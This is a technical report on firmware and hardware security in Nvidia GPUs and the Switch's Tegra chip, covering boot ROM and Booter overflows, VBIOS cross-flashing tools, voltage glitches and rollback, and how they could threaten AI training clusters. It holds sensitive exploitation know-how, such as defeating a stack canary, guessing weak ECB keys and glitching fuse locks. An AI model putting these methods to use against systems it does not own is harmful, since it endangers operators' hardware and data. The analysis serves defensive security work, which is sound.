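The boot ROM kept its stack in memory that the unsigned code had just been using, at a position that code chose. It also did not wait for memory transfers already under way to finish. Together, these weaknesses meant that a transfer begun just before the boot ROM started could overwrite its stack while it was checking a signature. In February 2019, hexkyz and SciresM spent about 300 to 400 hours between them working out the hidden code's behaviour from leftover data and debugging registers.

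They could eventually make the boot ROM accept any signature value they chose. By choosing the value from one of Nintendo's programs, they let their own code derive the same keys as that program. They also recovered the authentication key that Nvidia uses for its official TSEC code. The attack still worked after Nintendo's version 8.1.0 fixed every software flaw they knew of. According to Switchbrew, at least two other parties found the same flaw independently.

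After hexkyz and SciresM published their account in November 2021, plutooo described a way to get the secrets themselves. plutooo used the USB bug to control the main processor, then had the chip lower its own supply voltage until the TSEC made mistakes in its AES calculations while the rest of the chip seemed stable. A few thousand faulty results were enough to calculate the secrets, including those that the hardware never lets software read. plutooo published only hashes of the secrets.

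### Why a secret key on the chip is a weak point

The TSEC checks an authentication code by computing the correct one itself, so its security depends on keeping what it computes secret. Fake-signing, the boot ROM attack and the voltage attack each expose what it computes. Since all Tegra X1 consoles accept the same official programs, a key taken from one should work on the others.

A chip that checks RSA signatures never calculates a valid signature, so it cannot leak one. Public-key signatures would not have prevented the other failures, though. The overflow in Nintendo's signed program would have been just as exploitable if Nvidia had signed that program with RSA, and an attacker who can overwrite a boot ROM's stack may be able to skip the signature check. A chip also needs secret keys for other purposes, such as decrypting firmware, and voltage attacks might still expose those keys.

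### Which findings apply to GPUs

Fusée Gelée doesn't work on graphics cards. The bug is in the Tegra's USB recovery mode, and NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the official vulnerability record, lists only Tegra mobile processors as affected. The IOMMU trick worked only because of how Nintendo had written its start-up program.

According to hexkyz and SciresM, the boot ROM flaw is a hardware problem that affects every Falcon with a cryptographic unit and cannot be mitigated. Besides the TSEC, they exploited it on the Falcon that manages power for the Tegra X1's built-in Maxwell GPU, and recovered that Falcon's signing key, which differs from the TSEC's. They reported no test on a separate graphics card.

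Nvidia's own vulnerability notices support the broader claim. SecAlerts' *CVE-2021-23217* (2021), first published the day after the write-up, describes a precisely timed memory write that corrupts code execution in "GPU and Tegra hardware". This closely matches the boot ROM attack, and the affected products include desktop cards such as the GeForce GT 710. NIST's *CVE-2021-23201* describes how a privileged user can "generate valid microcode" by loading and exploiting vulnerable microcode, which appears to be fake-signing. NIST first rated the attack's complexity as low, then raised it to high in February 2022 after Nvidia reworded the description.

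There is less evidence about data-centre GPUs. vuln.today's *Jetson Tx2* reproduces a notice about data that the microcontroller leaves in memory. The notice lists Nvidia's DGX-1 servers with P100 and V100 GPUs, from the Pascal and Volta generations, and reports no patch. It rates the leak as medium in severity, but similar leftover data helped the researchers map the boot ROM on the Switch. A determined attacker could therefore plausibly reach heavy-secure mode on a P100 or V100, although the notice does not describe anyone doing so.

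On the GA102, the Ampere chip described earlier, the Linux driver selects RSA signatures. If its boot ROM requires RSA, the form of fake-signing used on the Switch should fail. It is unclear whether Nvidia also fixed the handling of memory transfers. Bugs in signed code, such as the one that Pry published in 2026, remain a threat either way.

An attacker would first need administrator rights on the host to use such a flaw against a training run. A Falcon stays halted at power-up until the host gives it code, so the attacker would also have to reload the implant after every power cycle, which means keeping control of the driver or some other firmware. But the implant would be harder to find than the one Zhu and colleagues built, because heavy-secure mode would hide it from the host.

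## The 2023 tools for flashing GeForce VBIOS images

A modified VBIOS would survive a loss of power, unlike an implant in a Falcon, so it matters whether an attacker can install one. In August 2023, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* reported that two free programs, OMGVflash and NVflashk, had again made it possible to install modified VBIOS images on many GeForce cards.

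The article claimed that the tools allowed cross-flashing, which means installing a genuine, signed image made for a different card, on models up to the RTX 40 series. It also claimed that on cards up to the RTX 20 series the tools bypassed the signature check, so owners could install images they had modified. The second claim is much more serious because a modified image could contain settings or code that Nvidia never approved, while cross-flashing limits an attacker to images Nvidia has already signed.

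Users of both tools posted logs of their attempts. The logs support the first claim for cards with the same GPU model but mostly contradict the second.

### How the tools work

Both tools are altered copies of NVFlash, Nvidia's program for reading and writing VBIOS images. TechPowerUp inspected them and found only a few changes to the original code.

Before NVFlash writes an image, it compares several identification numbers in the image with those of the card. According to kefi (2023), who admitted to some guesswork in *nvflashk*, the main ones are the device ID, which identifies the GPU chip, the subsystem ID, which identifies the circuit board, and the board ID, which identifies the combination of the two.

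kefi wrote NVflashk to get more power out of an ASUS RTX 4090. NVFlash had refused to install a 1,000-watt image made for extreme overclocking because the board IDs did not match. The card was a newer version that Nvidia had limited to 1.07 volts, and an owner of the older 1.1-volt version had installed the same image without trouble. On another forum, kefi wrote that the patch took a little under two hours. Tracing the error message back through the program led to an override for mismatches that Nvidia had written itself, and NVflashk simply keeps this override switched on.

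OMGVflash took much longer to develop, at least ten months. Its author, a forum user then known as Veii and now listed as Deleted member 218758, announced it in the thread *(omg)vflash* (2023). Veii listed ten checks that the tool bypasses, including two that prevent downgrades. According to Veii, NVFlash already allows more operations when the card holds one of Nvidia's engineering images, and OMGVflash gives everyone those permissions.

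Both ideas predate the 2023 tools. In *Patched NVFlash Allows RTX 20-series FE Cards to be Flashed*, btarunr reports that Nvidia removed an NVFlash option that let users ignore a board ID mismatch soon after the RTX 20 series came out, and that a modder called Vipeax released a patched version that ignored the mismatch anyway. WillyBilly06 has since extended the bypass to Nvidia's Blackwell generation in *Patched NVFlash for NVIDIA RTX 50 Series*.

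NVFlash runs on the host, so anyone who controls the host can change it, and Nvidia cannot prevent this for long. The ID checks in NVFlash protect owners from installing the wrong image by accident, but they do little to stop a hostile administrator.

NVFlash passes the image to microcode on one of the GPU's Falcon processors, and the microcode makes further checks before it writes to the flash chip. An attacker can't patch this microcode as easily as a Windows program, because a Falcon won't run altered code in heavy-secure mode.

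One log in the *nvflashk* thread shows both stages. The owner of an RTX 2070 Super tried to install an image for the faster RTX 2080 Super. NVflash found that the device, subsystem and board IDs were wrong, prompted the owner to type "YES" three times, and continued. The GPU's microcode then rejected the first block of data because the image's device ID did not match the chip.

| Check | Where it runs | What happened when users tried to get past it |
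|---|---|---|
| Subsystem ID and board ID | NVFlash, on the host | The patched tools ignored mismatches |
| Image version | NVFlash, on the host | The tool warned the user, who confirmed the downgrade |
| Device ID | NVFlash, then the GPU's microcode | The patched tools ignored mismatches, but the microcode refused the image |
| Signature | The GPU's microcode | The microcode refused altered GTX 1070 Ti images |

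### Attempts to install modified images

The clearest test of the signature check comes from the *(omg)vflash* thread, where the owner of a GTX 1070 Ti, a Pascal card, tried to change the text the card displays at start-up. This should have no effect on how the card works. One image had two letters swapped, another had a single letter changed, and a third had the same kind of change plus a corrected checksum. OMGVflash passed all three to the GPU, but the microcode rejected them with an error code for a failed VBIOS signature check. The owner later reinstalled the original image and immediately tried again. One of the error codes changed, but the signature check still failed.

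Veii attributed such failures to users not correcting the image's checksums. A checksum is a simple total that catches accidental damage, and anyone can recalculate it after changing a file. Veii added that the owner's editing program looked for the checksum in the wrong place on desktop cards.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with another user's experiment in the *(omg)vflash* thread. That user changed two bytes of a GTX 1050 Ti image in an area that the signature does not cover. This changed the file's 32-bit checksum, but unpatched NVFlash installed the image, and the changes survived a restart. The deciding factor was probably whether the changed bytes were signed.

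The experiment also shows that part of a "signed" VBIOS can be unsigned. The user did not find out what the two bytes control, and changing them had no reported effect. An attacker would need to find unsigned data that affects something important, or that a signed program handles badly, as happened on the Switch.

Veii did report installing an altered image on a GTX 1080 Ti, but Windows then showed "Code 43", the error it gives when it has stopped a faulty device. Veii later explained that Nvidia's driver does not work with a card that has an unsigned image, and that newer cards block the installation itself. Someone who controls the host could also try to patch the driver, though Veii expected this to work only briefly. On a training cluster, a GPU that did not work with the normal driver would attract attention immediately.

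The evidence is thinner for the RTX 20 series, about which the article made its boldest claim. One user inserted part of a professional card's image into an image for an RTX 2080 Super, and both tools reported a successful update. After restarting, the user compared the card's contents with the file and found differences in the certificate of the second firmware copy and in a separate area for card data. The user concluded that neither tool had bypassed the GPU's verification. It is unclear whether the card ever ran the inserted part, which came from a genuine image and so may have had its own valid signature. The owner of a GTX 1660 Super, a card of the same generation, tried to change the memory timings and failed. Veii attributed the failure to the signature.

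kefi and Veii also described their tools more cautiously than the headline did. kefi did not believe that NVflashk could install modified images. Veii promised in the announcement that owners could flash almost anything with correct checksums, but wrote in the same thread that the tool could not flash "random files". Veii was still trying to get modified Pascal and Turing images to start. A reader argued in a comment on OSnews at the time that Nvidia's signing was intact and that the tools had only removed the updater's check that an image suits the card.

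This was nearly right, although the GPU's microcode also checks one of the IDs. The available logs contain no case in which either tool got a modified image past the signature check and the image then worked normally. In 2024, a user in the forum discussion of *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* wrote that the tools had not removed every restriction and that nobody had made a VBIOS editor for Turing or newer cards.

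HotHardware dates the VBIOS lock to the GeForce 900 series (Maxwell), but btarunr dates it to Pascal, the next generation, and Veii described everything older than Pascal as completely unlocked. Maxwell cards may therefore have had a signed boot chain without an effective lock on the VBIOS. In the 2024 discussion, another user recalled that some laptop GPUs apparently accept broken images if the owner writes them with a hardware programmer. If so, only the check during flashing protected those parts of the image, and anyone with physical access could bypass it.

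### What a valid signature leaves open

Cross-flashing worked for many owners. In the *(omg)vflash* thread, the owner of a Gigabyte RTX 4070 replaced the card's 250-watt image with a 320-watt one from a faster Gigabyte model. An owner of a 350-watt MSI RTX 3080 used NVflashk to install an ASUS image with a 450-watt limit. Nvidia had signed all four images, so neither flash depended on a signature check failing.

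A valid signature does not tie an image to a particular card. To check that an image belongs on a card, the GPU has to compare something in the image with something fixed in the GPU's hardware. The microcode compares device IDs, but many cards from different manufacturers have the same device ID, and the logs show no equivalent check by the chip for the circuit board. The RTX 4070 images therefore passed, even though their power limits differed by 70 watts.

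Cards sold under the same name can have different device IDs. One owner tried to replace the image on an RTX 2060 Super with one from another version of the card, but the GPU rejected it because the device IDs differed. Some forum users say that soldering can change the ID a GPU reports, but this requires physical access to the card.

A signature does not show that an image is recent either. In one log, OMGVflash warned that a GTX 1060 image was older than the installed one, then let the user continue. The attempt later failed, but the user had also edited the image, so its age may not have been the cause. On some RTX 2080 Ti cards, Nvidia's later images blocked downgrades, and Veii advised owners to write an older image with a hardware programmer.

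### The risk to server GPUs

A server GPU's VBIOS also limits its power. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Tesla V100 16 GB BIOS*, the image for one version of the V100, Nvidia's Volta data-centre GPU, sets a limit of 300 watts. Software can lower this limit by up to 67 per cent but cannot raise it. If a V100 accepted a genuine image with different limits, an attacker could make it run slower, or possibly hotter than its cooling allows.

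GeForce owners have already seen some of the possible effects:

- After cross-flashing, an RTX 3070 Ti stayed at 300 MHz under load until its owner restored the original image. Another user with similar symptoms on a laptop GPU saw power readings above 700 watts, so these GPUs may have slowed down because the new image misread their power sensors.
- An RTX 3090 Founders Edition with a 1,000-watt image from another manufacturer stopped every motherboard its owner tried from starting, according to a post in the *nvflashk* thread. Veii explained that cards built for extreme overclocking have different power circuits.
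- kefi warned that cross-flashed cards often lose accurate power readings, which would make a dangerous power limit harder to notice.

These effects could delay a training run or damage hardware, and an unstable GPU might make calculation errors. But all the code would still be Nvidia's, so cross-flashing alone would not let an attacker copy a model's weights or change them in a chosen way. It is also a poor way to slow a GPU down, because an administrator who can run NVFlash could instead lower a V100's power limit to about 100 watts in software. A genuine image also reports its own version number, so an operator who compared VBIOS versions across the cluster would probably find the GPU that didn't match.

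No user in these threads clearly managed to cross-flash a server GPU. The best-documented attempts were on a Tesla P100, a Pascal data-centre card, whose owner wanted to install the image of a Quadro GP100 workstation card. The owner reported in the *(omg)vflash* thread that the attempt with OMGVflash failed. Another modified version of NVFlash stopped with a "GPU mismatch" error before it wrote anything. On a different forum, in *Passing along the news. omg(vflash)*, a P100 owner reported trying five or six versions of NVFlash without success. The two cards have different device IDs, so the P100's microcode would probably have rejected the image even if NVFlash had sent it.

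One possible exception is a second-hand V100 that trashbag123 described in 2024. The card was built for an ordinary expansion slot but reported the ID of an SXM3 model, a version for a different kind of server socket. The buyer suspected that a previous owner had cross-flashed it, and none of the patched tools could reverse the change. The post does not establish how the card got that ID, and a hardware modification could also explain it.

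All of these attempts used images with a different device ID. An attacker would be more likely to succeed with an old image for exactly the same server GPU, preferably one with a known vulnerability. Such an image has a valid signature and the right IDs, so stopping it depends on the GPU's rollback protection.

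## The 2026 unlocks of Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs

Instead of an old VBIOS, an attacker can use another signed program with a known flaw if the GPU will still run it. In 2026 two separate efforts used such a program to take control of an Nvidia chip in heavy-secure mode, and a third changed the same chip's fuses by disturbing its power supply. All three targeted the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia sold for mining cryptocurrency, to get more memory and speed out of cheap hardware. But the card contains the GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU, and the privileges that removed the card's limits would be just as useful to a saboteur.

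### A mining card with the A100's chip

Nvidia released the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining Ethereum, which depends more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. The card kept the A100's memory speed, about 1,500 GB/s according to niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, but Nvidia restricted almost everything else. It cost about $5,000 new, and second-hand prices fell to $400 or $500 when Ethereum stopped using mining.

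Nvidia severely restricted the CMP 170HX. *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (King of Computer Media, 2026), an article from KOCPC, gives the card's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) as 0.39 teraflops, or trillion operations per second. That is about 2 per cent of an A100's speed. Programs could use only 8 or 10 GB of memory, depending on the version. Nvidia also disabled NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and cut the connection to the host to about 1 GB/s.

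Nvidia sells the GA100 in almost 20 products, according to Kate, whose voltage attack on the chip is the third of the 2026 results. Every chip is made with 128 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic cores. Nvidia then disables some of them, partly because of manufacturing defects and partly to sell versions at different prices. A retail A100 has 108 of these blocks. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Mining Card Tested* lists 4,480 cores for the 8 GB mining card, or 70 blocks of 64 cores. Many of the disabled parts work, which gave owners a reason to look for a way to switch them back on.

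### Pry's overflow in the signed Booter

The first result is the flaw that Pry published in June 2026 in the paper *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*. According to King of Computer Media, the attack runs entirely in software, so the owner does not have to open the card or connect a debugger.

The target is Booter, Nvidia's signed loader for the GSP firmware. To verify that firmware, Booter must fetch the firmware's signature data from the host by DMA (direct memory access), in which the processor specifies the source, destination and length, and separate hardware copies the data. Booter's signature-checking code took the length from a field that the host controls and did not check that the data would fit in the buffer. A host that gave too large a length could therefore overwrite the memory beyond the buffer, including the return address of the running routine. Nintendo's signed program on the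 Switch had much the same flaw.

Nvidia had compiled in a stack canary, a defence against overflows. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of competitions in securing small embedded devices, describes a canary as a random value placed on the stack just before the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address has to overwrite the canary first.

Suppose the program's reference value is 58. When a routine starts, it puts a copy of 58 on the stack. An overflow then changes the copy to 7 on its way to the return address. Before returning, the routine compares the copy with the reference, finds 7 instead of 58, and halts.

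This works only if the overflow cannot also reach the reference. On the Falcon, Nvidia's tools put the reference at the end of the program's data, in ordinary memory that the processor cannot make read-only. Pry's overflow was long enough to cover the reference, the copy and the return address, and it filled all of them with one value. In the example, the reference and the copy would both be 7, so the comparison would succeed and the routine would return to wherever the attacker wants.

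The 2025 study gives a different reason why canaries are weaker on microcontrollers. They often lack a good source of random numbers, and they keep one canary value for a long time, which makes the value easier to guess or learn. Pry worked without the value, so better random numbers would not have helped. Only 2 of the competition's 47 teams turned canaries on, so Nvidia was ahead of most of them in this respect.

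According to King of Computer Media, Pry says nobody at Nvidia caught the unchecked copy because automatic code checkers follow processor instructions and calls to standard library functions. A DMA transfer appears in the code as a few writes to hardware registers, so the checkers do not recognise it as a copy that could overflow. Pry recommends that customers who share GPUs between tenants ask vendors for a security analysis that covers DMA.

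Heavy-secure mode makes attacks harder to develop because the host cannot see the Falcon's memory while signed code runs. The memory contents were still predictable, because Booter runs alone, without interruptions or dynamic memory allocation, and so behaves identically every time. Pry wrote a simulator of the processor, ran the same Booter image in it, and saw what the memory would contain at the moment of the overflow.

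Pry did not have to stay in heavy-secure mode. The attack changed the privilege masks so that the host could write to registers that override the fuses, then made the remaining changes from an ordinary program on the host. The chip keeps these overrides in a part that stays powered during a reset, so neither a reset nor reinstalling the driver clears them. King of Computer Media writes that the procedure is needed only once, but that probably holds only until the card loses power, because a register, unlike a fuse, loses its contents without power.

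Pry could raise the host connection only to PCIe 2.0 speed, and using all 16 lanes required soldering on 24 capacitors because Nvidia had left out the ones for 12 lanes. Attempts to change the memory chips' settings also failed, because the registers that control them accept writes only from particular parts of the GPU. Pry says nobody has found a way around these limits, which doesn't prove that they are secure.

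#### The "31 times" figure

King of Computer Media gives the improvement in FP32 as "0.39 TFLOPS to 94 TFLOPS" and calls this 31 times faster. The two statements cannot both be right, since 94 divided by 0.39 is 241. The card's specifications help to settle it. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1,410 MHz, so 4,480 cores can reach:

4,480 × 2 × 1.41 billion = 12.6 teraflops.

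This is 32 times the original 0.39 teraflops, close to the reported 31. The chip cannot reach 94 teraflops in FP32, since that is nearly five times the speed of an A100, which uses the same chip. Even Kate's card, with 124 blocks enabled, measured only 22.8. The true result was therefore almost certainly about 12 teraflops. The article gives 12 teraflops as the new 64-bit speed, but the GA100 does 64-bit arithmetic at half its FP32 rate, so that figure should have been about 6. The article may list the FP32 result under the wrong label.

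### Krohn and the encrypted firmware

In September, Krohn (2026) presented *FACEB13D exploit* at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, describing an attack on the same card that also used an overflow in Booter. It may well be the same flaw as Pry's, though Krohn does not identify it as such in the summary. The talk adds an account of how outsiders could read Booter, which Nvidia encrypts as well as signs.

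The signature determines which code the chip will run, while encryption only prevents people from reading that code. Breaking the encryption does not let anyone sign a new program, but it makes bugs in the existing ones much easier to find.

Krohn's team noticed that Nvidia ships each piece of GA100 firmware in two versions, one for production chips and one for testing, with separate keys. They then compared the mining card's firmware with the A100's and found that Nvidia had used the AES cipher in a weak way.

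AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. In the simplest arrangement, electronic codebook (ECB), it encrypts every block independently with the same key, so identical blocks of code become identical blocks of ciphertext. If a program consists of a block A followed by three blocks of zeros, an outsider might see Q, K, K, K. The outsider can't decrypt K but might guess that it stands for zeros, because it repeats and programs often end with zeros to fill the available space. Cipher block chaining hides this repetition by mixing each block with the previous block's ciphertext before encrypting it. The same program might then become Q, R, S, T, with no repeated blocks.

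Nvidia had used ECB. The team used the repetition at the end of each section to infer which ciphertext stood for a block of zeros. They could then test a guessed key by encrypting a block of zeros with it and checking whether the result matched. They still had to guess the key, because AES is designed to withstand attackers who know some of the original text. The key for the test versions turned out to be guessable. A randomly chosen AES key would have been safe from this attack, even with ECB, because nobody can try enough keys to find it.

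With the test version decrypted, the team could disassemble Booter, find the overflow and build their attack from fragments of Booter's own code, a technique called return-oriented programming that was also used on the Switch.

Krohn reports 64 GB of usable memory and "200 TFLOPS" of compute. The compute figure cannot be compared with Pry's or Kate's because the summary does not specify the type of arithmetic. It probably refers to the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, because it is far above the 50 teraflops Krohn gives for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) on the ordinary cores. Krohn notes that Nvidia had never restricted this FP16 speed. Owners were already using the cards to generate text with language models before the unlocks, but 8 or 10 GB of memory limited them to small models.

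#### Fuses or firmware

To find the source of the limits, Krohn's team installed several versions of the mining card's VBIOS on an A100 engineering sample. They concluded that the VBIOS, not fuses or defects, imposes the limits. King of Computer Media attributes them to fuses that Nvidia burned at the factory.

Both accounts are partly right. In King of Computer Media's own description of Pry's work, heavy-secure firmware reads the fuses and then enforces what they specify. The fuse records the limit, but firmware applies it through registers, so a software attack that takes control of the firmware or the registers can override the limit.

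The experiment with the engineering sample shows that the mining VBIOS can restrict a chip by itself. It does not rule out restrictive fuses on mining cards, because the engineering sample would not have had them. Kate's results suggest that mining cards do have such fuses. After every software unlock, some memory and many of the multiprocessors remained disabled, and new fuses re-enabled them.

### Kate's voltage glitch

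Kate published the third result on 10 November 2026. She used a very brief voltage drop, called a glitch, to get permission to burn fuses, whereas plutooo had lowered the Switch chip's supply voltage to extract secrets.

Fuses on the GA100 control which parts of the chip are enabled and restrict further changes to the fuses. Because this lock is itself stored as fuse values, the chip has to read them each time it starts to enforce it. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the brief voltage drop makes the fuse controller misread some of its settings during start-up. The lock is then missing for that session, and the operator can burn new fuses. The misreading lasts only until the next restart, but the burned fuses are permanent.

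Burning fuses helps an attacker here only because some fuses on the GA100 loosen restrictions. Popular AI describes the new fuses as records that re-enable working hardware. Such records are useful to a manufacturer that wants to make many products from one chip.

Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the cost of the equipment at $8, and another developer adapted the method to a small hobbyist computer, the Raspberry Pi Pico 2. Popular AI reports that one hobbyist succeeded on 15 November after nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Other owners reported both successes and failures while burning the fuses.

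The figures for the 8 GB card compare as follows. The FP32 speed after the software unlock is the maximum calculated above, and the other figures come from Kate, Krohn, Popular AI and King of Computer Media.

| | As sold | After software unlock | After Kate's method | Retail A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | 80 GB |
| Active multiprocessors | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
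| FP32, teraflops | 0.39 | About 12.6 | 22.8 | About 19.5 |
| FP16 on ordinary cores, teraflops | About 50 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |

In the last row's test, the software unlock gave no speedup, because Nvidia had not limited FP16 on the ordinary cores. The increase to 85.9 came from the additional multiprocessors, which only the new fuses could enable.

Kate describes the modified card as about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, points out that this figure comes from one benchmark. The benchmark measures multiplication and addition on the ordinary cores, whereas AI training relies mostly on the tensor cores. Still, the tested card was 18 per cent faster, which is about what the hardware should give, since it had 15 per cent more multiprocessors than the A100 (124 compared with 108).

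Two modified cards also communicated over NVLink. Kate expected the method to unlock several other features, such as video decoding and dividing one GPU among users, but had not tested those two.

A buyer who checked would notice that the modified cards are not A100s, because Nvidia's status tool listed them as "NVIDIA Graphics Device", with the same device ID that Popular AI gives for the unmodified 8 GB card. It is unclear whether someone could also change the ID by burning fuses.

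#### How much memory the cards have

Press accounts disagree about the card's memory mainly because Nvidia sold two versions, and the one with less advertised memory has more installed. Kate found that the version advertised as 8 GB has about 80 GB, and the version advertised as 10 GB has about 40 GB.

Most of the software unlocks use cmpunlocker, Amogh Munikote's modification of Nvidia's Linux driver. Popular AI reports that it gives 64 GB of memory on the 8 GB version and 40 GB on the 10 GB version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* also gives the 64 GB figure. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a user proposed in August to build a machine around eight such cards, but was unsure whether the forum allowed the subject.

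The difference between 64 and 80 GB probably comes from the number of active memory stacks. Each stack has a 1,024-bit connection, and The FPS Review lists a 4,096-bit connection for the 8 GB card as sold, which means four stacks are active. If each holds 16 GB, four make 64 GB and five make 80 GB. Kate's speed measurements fit this explanation, since the modified card read memory at 1,883 GB/s, about a quarter faster than the original 1,493 GB/s. The software unlock seems to restore the full capacity of the four active stacks but leave the fifth off until someone burns new fuses. On Kate's tenth card, which stayed at 64 GB, the fifth stack may have been defective.

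The claim that the 10 GB version can be unlocked to 80 GB is harder to settle. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* repeats it for "certain 10 GB models". King of Computer Media attributes it to Pry, who wrote a different value to every address and read them all back. This test should catch the usual error, in which the card reports more memory than it has and two addresses refer to the same physical memory. But Popular AI reports that when other people set the 10 GB version to report 80 GB, programs hung or failed once they used more than about 40 GB. Pry may have had an unusual card, or the article may have confused the two versions. For an ordinary 10 GB card, 40 GB is the better-supported figure.

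### The GeForce tensor unlocks

In October 2026, between Krohn's talk and Kate's article, modders applied a similar technique to ordinary gaming cards. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* describes three free tools, one each for Turing (RTX 20), Ampere (RTX 30) and Ada (RTX 40).

The limit they remove affects the tensor cores. To multiply two matrices, a GPU multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds up the results. AI software usually stores the numbers in 16 bits to save memory but adds up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Most training works this way. GeForce cards multiply matrices half as fast when they add in 32 bits as when they add in 16, although Nvidia's workstation cards with the same chips add in 32 bits at full speed. Nvidia discloses this limit in its published specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX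 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

The first tool, gpu-unlock, by a developer called Zagitta, is a Linux kernel module that runs before Nvidia's driver. It changes two registers that select the speed of the tensor cores, resets the card, and lets the normal driver take over. The owner does not have to install a VBIOS or modify the driver.

| Card | What was measured | Before (teraflops) | After (teraflops) |
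|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Peak rate of tensor instructions | 165.6 | 331.6 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | Matrix multiplication in BF16, a 16-bit format | 87.5 | 157.4 |
| RTX 3090 | Matrix multiplication in PyTorch, a common AI library | 73.0 | 122.8 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16 with 32-bit addition | 59.9 | 111 |

The figures for the RTX 3090 and 2080 Ti come from a social media post reproduced in *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, 2026). Real workloads gain less than the table suggests. An independent owner of an RTX 4090 found matrix calculations only 12 to 34 per cent faster, and the developer of the Turing tool measured gains of 36 to 64 per cent. A chatbot produces its answers at almost the same speed as before, because its speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its memory.

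#### What the tools exploit

TechSpot describes the change to the registers but not how the module gets permission to make it. If any program on the host could write to them, Nvidia's limit would have been easy to remove, and someone would probably have done so years ago. Tom's Hardware calls the method a "firmware exploit", and Popular AI names gpu-unlock among the projects that continue Munikote's work on the mining card. Most likely, the tools first exploit a flaw in signed Falcon code, as Pry did, and then use heavy-secure privileges to open the registers to the host. The articles do not name the flaw, so it is uncertain whether all three generations share the one in Booter.

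If this explanation is right, the tools matter for security beyond gaming cards. Owners of workstation cards had no reason to try the tools, because those cards have no such speed limit to remove. But according to TechSpot, the RTX A6000 workstation card uses the same chip as a GeForce model, so a flaw in the signed code for that chip could affect it too.

The effect lasts only until the computer restarts, according to Olšan's article on a Czech technology site, *Odemykání GPU je zpět. Mod obnovuje uměle omezený výkon karet GeForce*. The registers keep their new values through the module's reset, much as Pry's overrides did, but the module must set them again at each startup. An attacker using this method would therefore need to keep a program on the host, which security tools are more likely to scan. Olšan considers the temporary effect an advantage for owners, because a failed attempt cannot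 permanently disable the card.

No tool for the Blackwell-based RTX 50 series seems to have appeared by late October. This is weak evidence that those cards are safe. Perhaps nobody has finished adapting the method, or Blackwell's different startup process may prevent it.

### Why a repaired Booter is not enough

Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the glitch before publishing it, and decided to publish after another researcher independently found the same weakness. It is unclear whether Nvidia has responded to any of the 2026 unlocks or patched them, as TechSpot and King of Computer Media mention neither a response nor a patch. Olšan recalls that Nvidia's driver updates blocked similar tools when it was restricting cryptocurrency mining on GeForce cards, and wonders if the company will do so again.

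Nvidia could easily fix the unchecked copy in Booter, sign the new version and include it in the next driver, but this would not protect a card from rollback. The flawed version's signature remains valid, anyone can get the file from an old driver, and the host controls which file the GPU receives.

An up-to-date driver would not prevent this either. gpu-unlock runs before the driver loads and then hands the card over to it. An attacker could do the same with an old Booter, and an administrator who later checked the driver would find the current version, correctly installed.

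Only the GPU can reject the old Booter. The Switch's TSEC had no version fuses for this, but the newer GPUs have them, and raising the minimum version on a card should make its boot ROM reject the flawed Booter whatever the host does. However, somebody has to burn that fuse on every card already sold, and every driver that includes the old Booter would then permanently stop working on the card. If a data centre returned to one of those drivers after a faulty update, its GPUs would no longer start.

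Owners who want the unlock can refuse any update that burns the fuse. A company that runs a training cluster would want the fuse burned, and could install such an update on all its GPUs before an attack. There is no sign that Nvidia has offered one for the CMP 170HX. On 4 December 2026, almost six months after Pry's paper, Popular AI still recommended the software unlock to owners and warned them to check which driver versions it supports.

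The A100 is probably exposed to the same attack. It contains the same chip as the mining card, and Krohn's team could learn about the mining card by comparing the two cards' firmware. However, the published demonstrations are on mining cards, whose owners had something to gain from unlocking them. An attacker would need administrator rights on the host, but not physical access to the GPU.

King of Computer Media also warns that flaws of this kind threaten confidential computing on the Hopper-based H100 and on Blackwell, because that feature relies on heavy-secure firmware as its root of trust. Pry's attack does not establish this, because it succeeded on an Ampere chip, and Hopper and Blackwell verify their first firmware on a different processor.

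Version fuses may not stop someone with physical access. According to Kate, the glitch can make the chip read all its fuses as zero, which could let an outdated Booter through. Nvidia cannot fix this with an update because the fuse controller is part of the silicon, and it cannot restore fuses that owners have already burned.

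## Secure boot on Hopper and Blackwell

In the documented boot process for Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a separate processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) does the job previously done by Booter, the signed loader that Pry and Krohn attacked. Nvidia kept this design for Blackwell. The FSP has its own boot ROM and starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host. According to Linux kernel documentation, it has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads.

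People outside Nvidia know the order of the boot steps but little about the code. In the thread *About CE and SEC2* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked how two of the H100's security components work and was told that Nvidia does not document them further. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, give a more detailed account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They reconstructed the system from patents, talks, Nvidia's open-source driver code and the traffic between the driver and an H100.

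### From power-on to the GSP firmware

An Nvidia engineer gave the order of the chain in another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. Together with the other two accounts, it gives this sequence:

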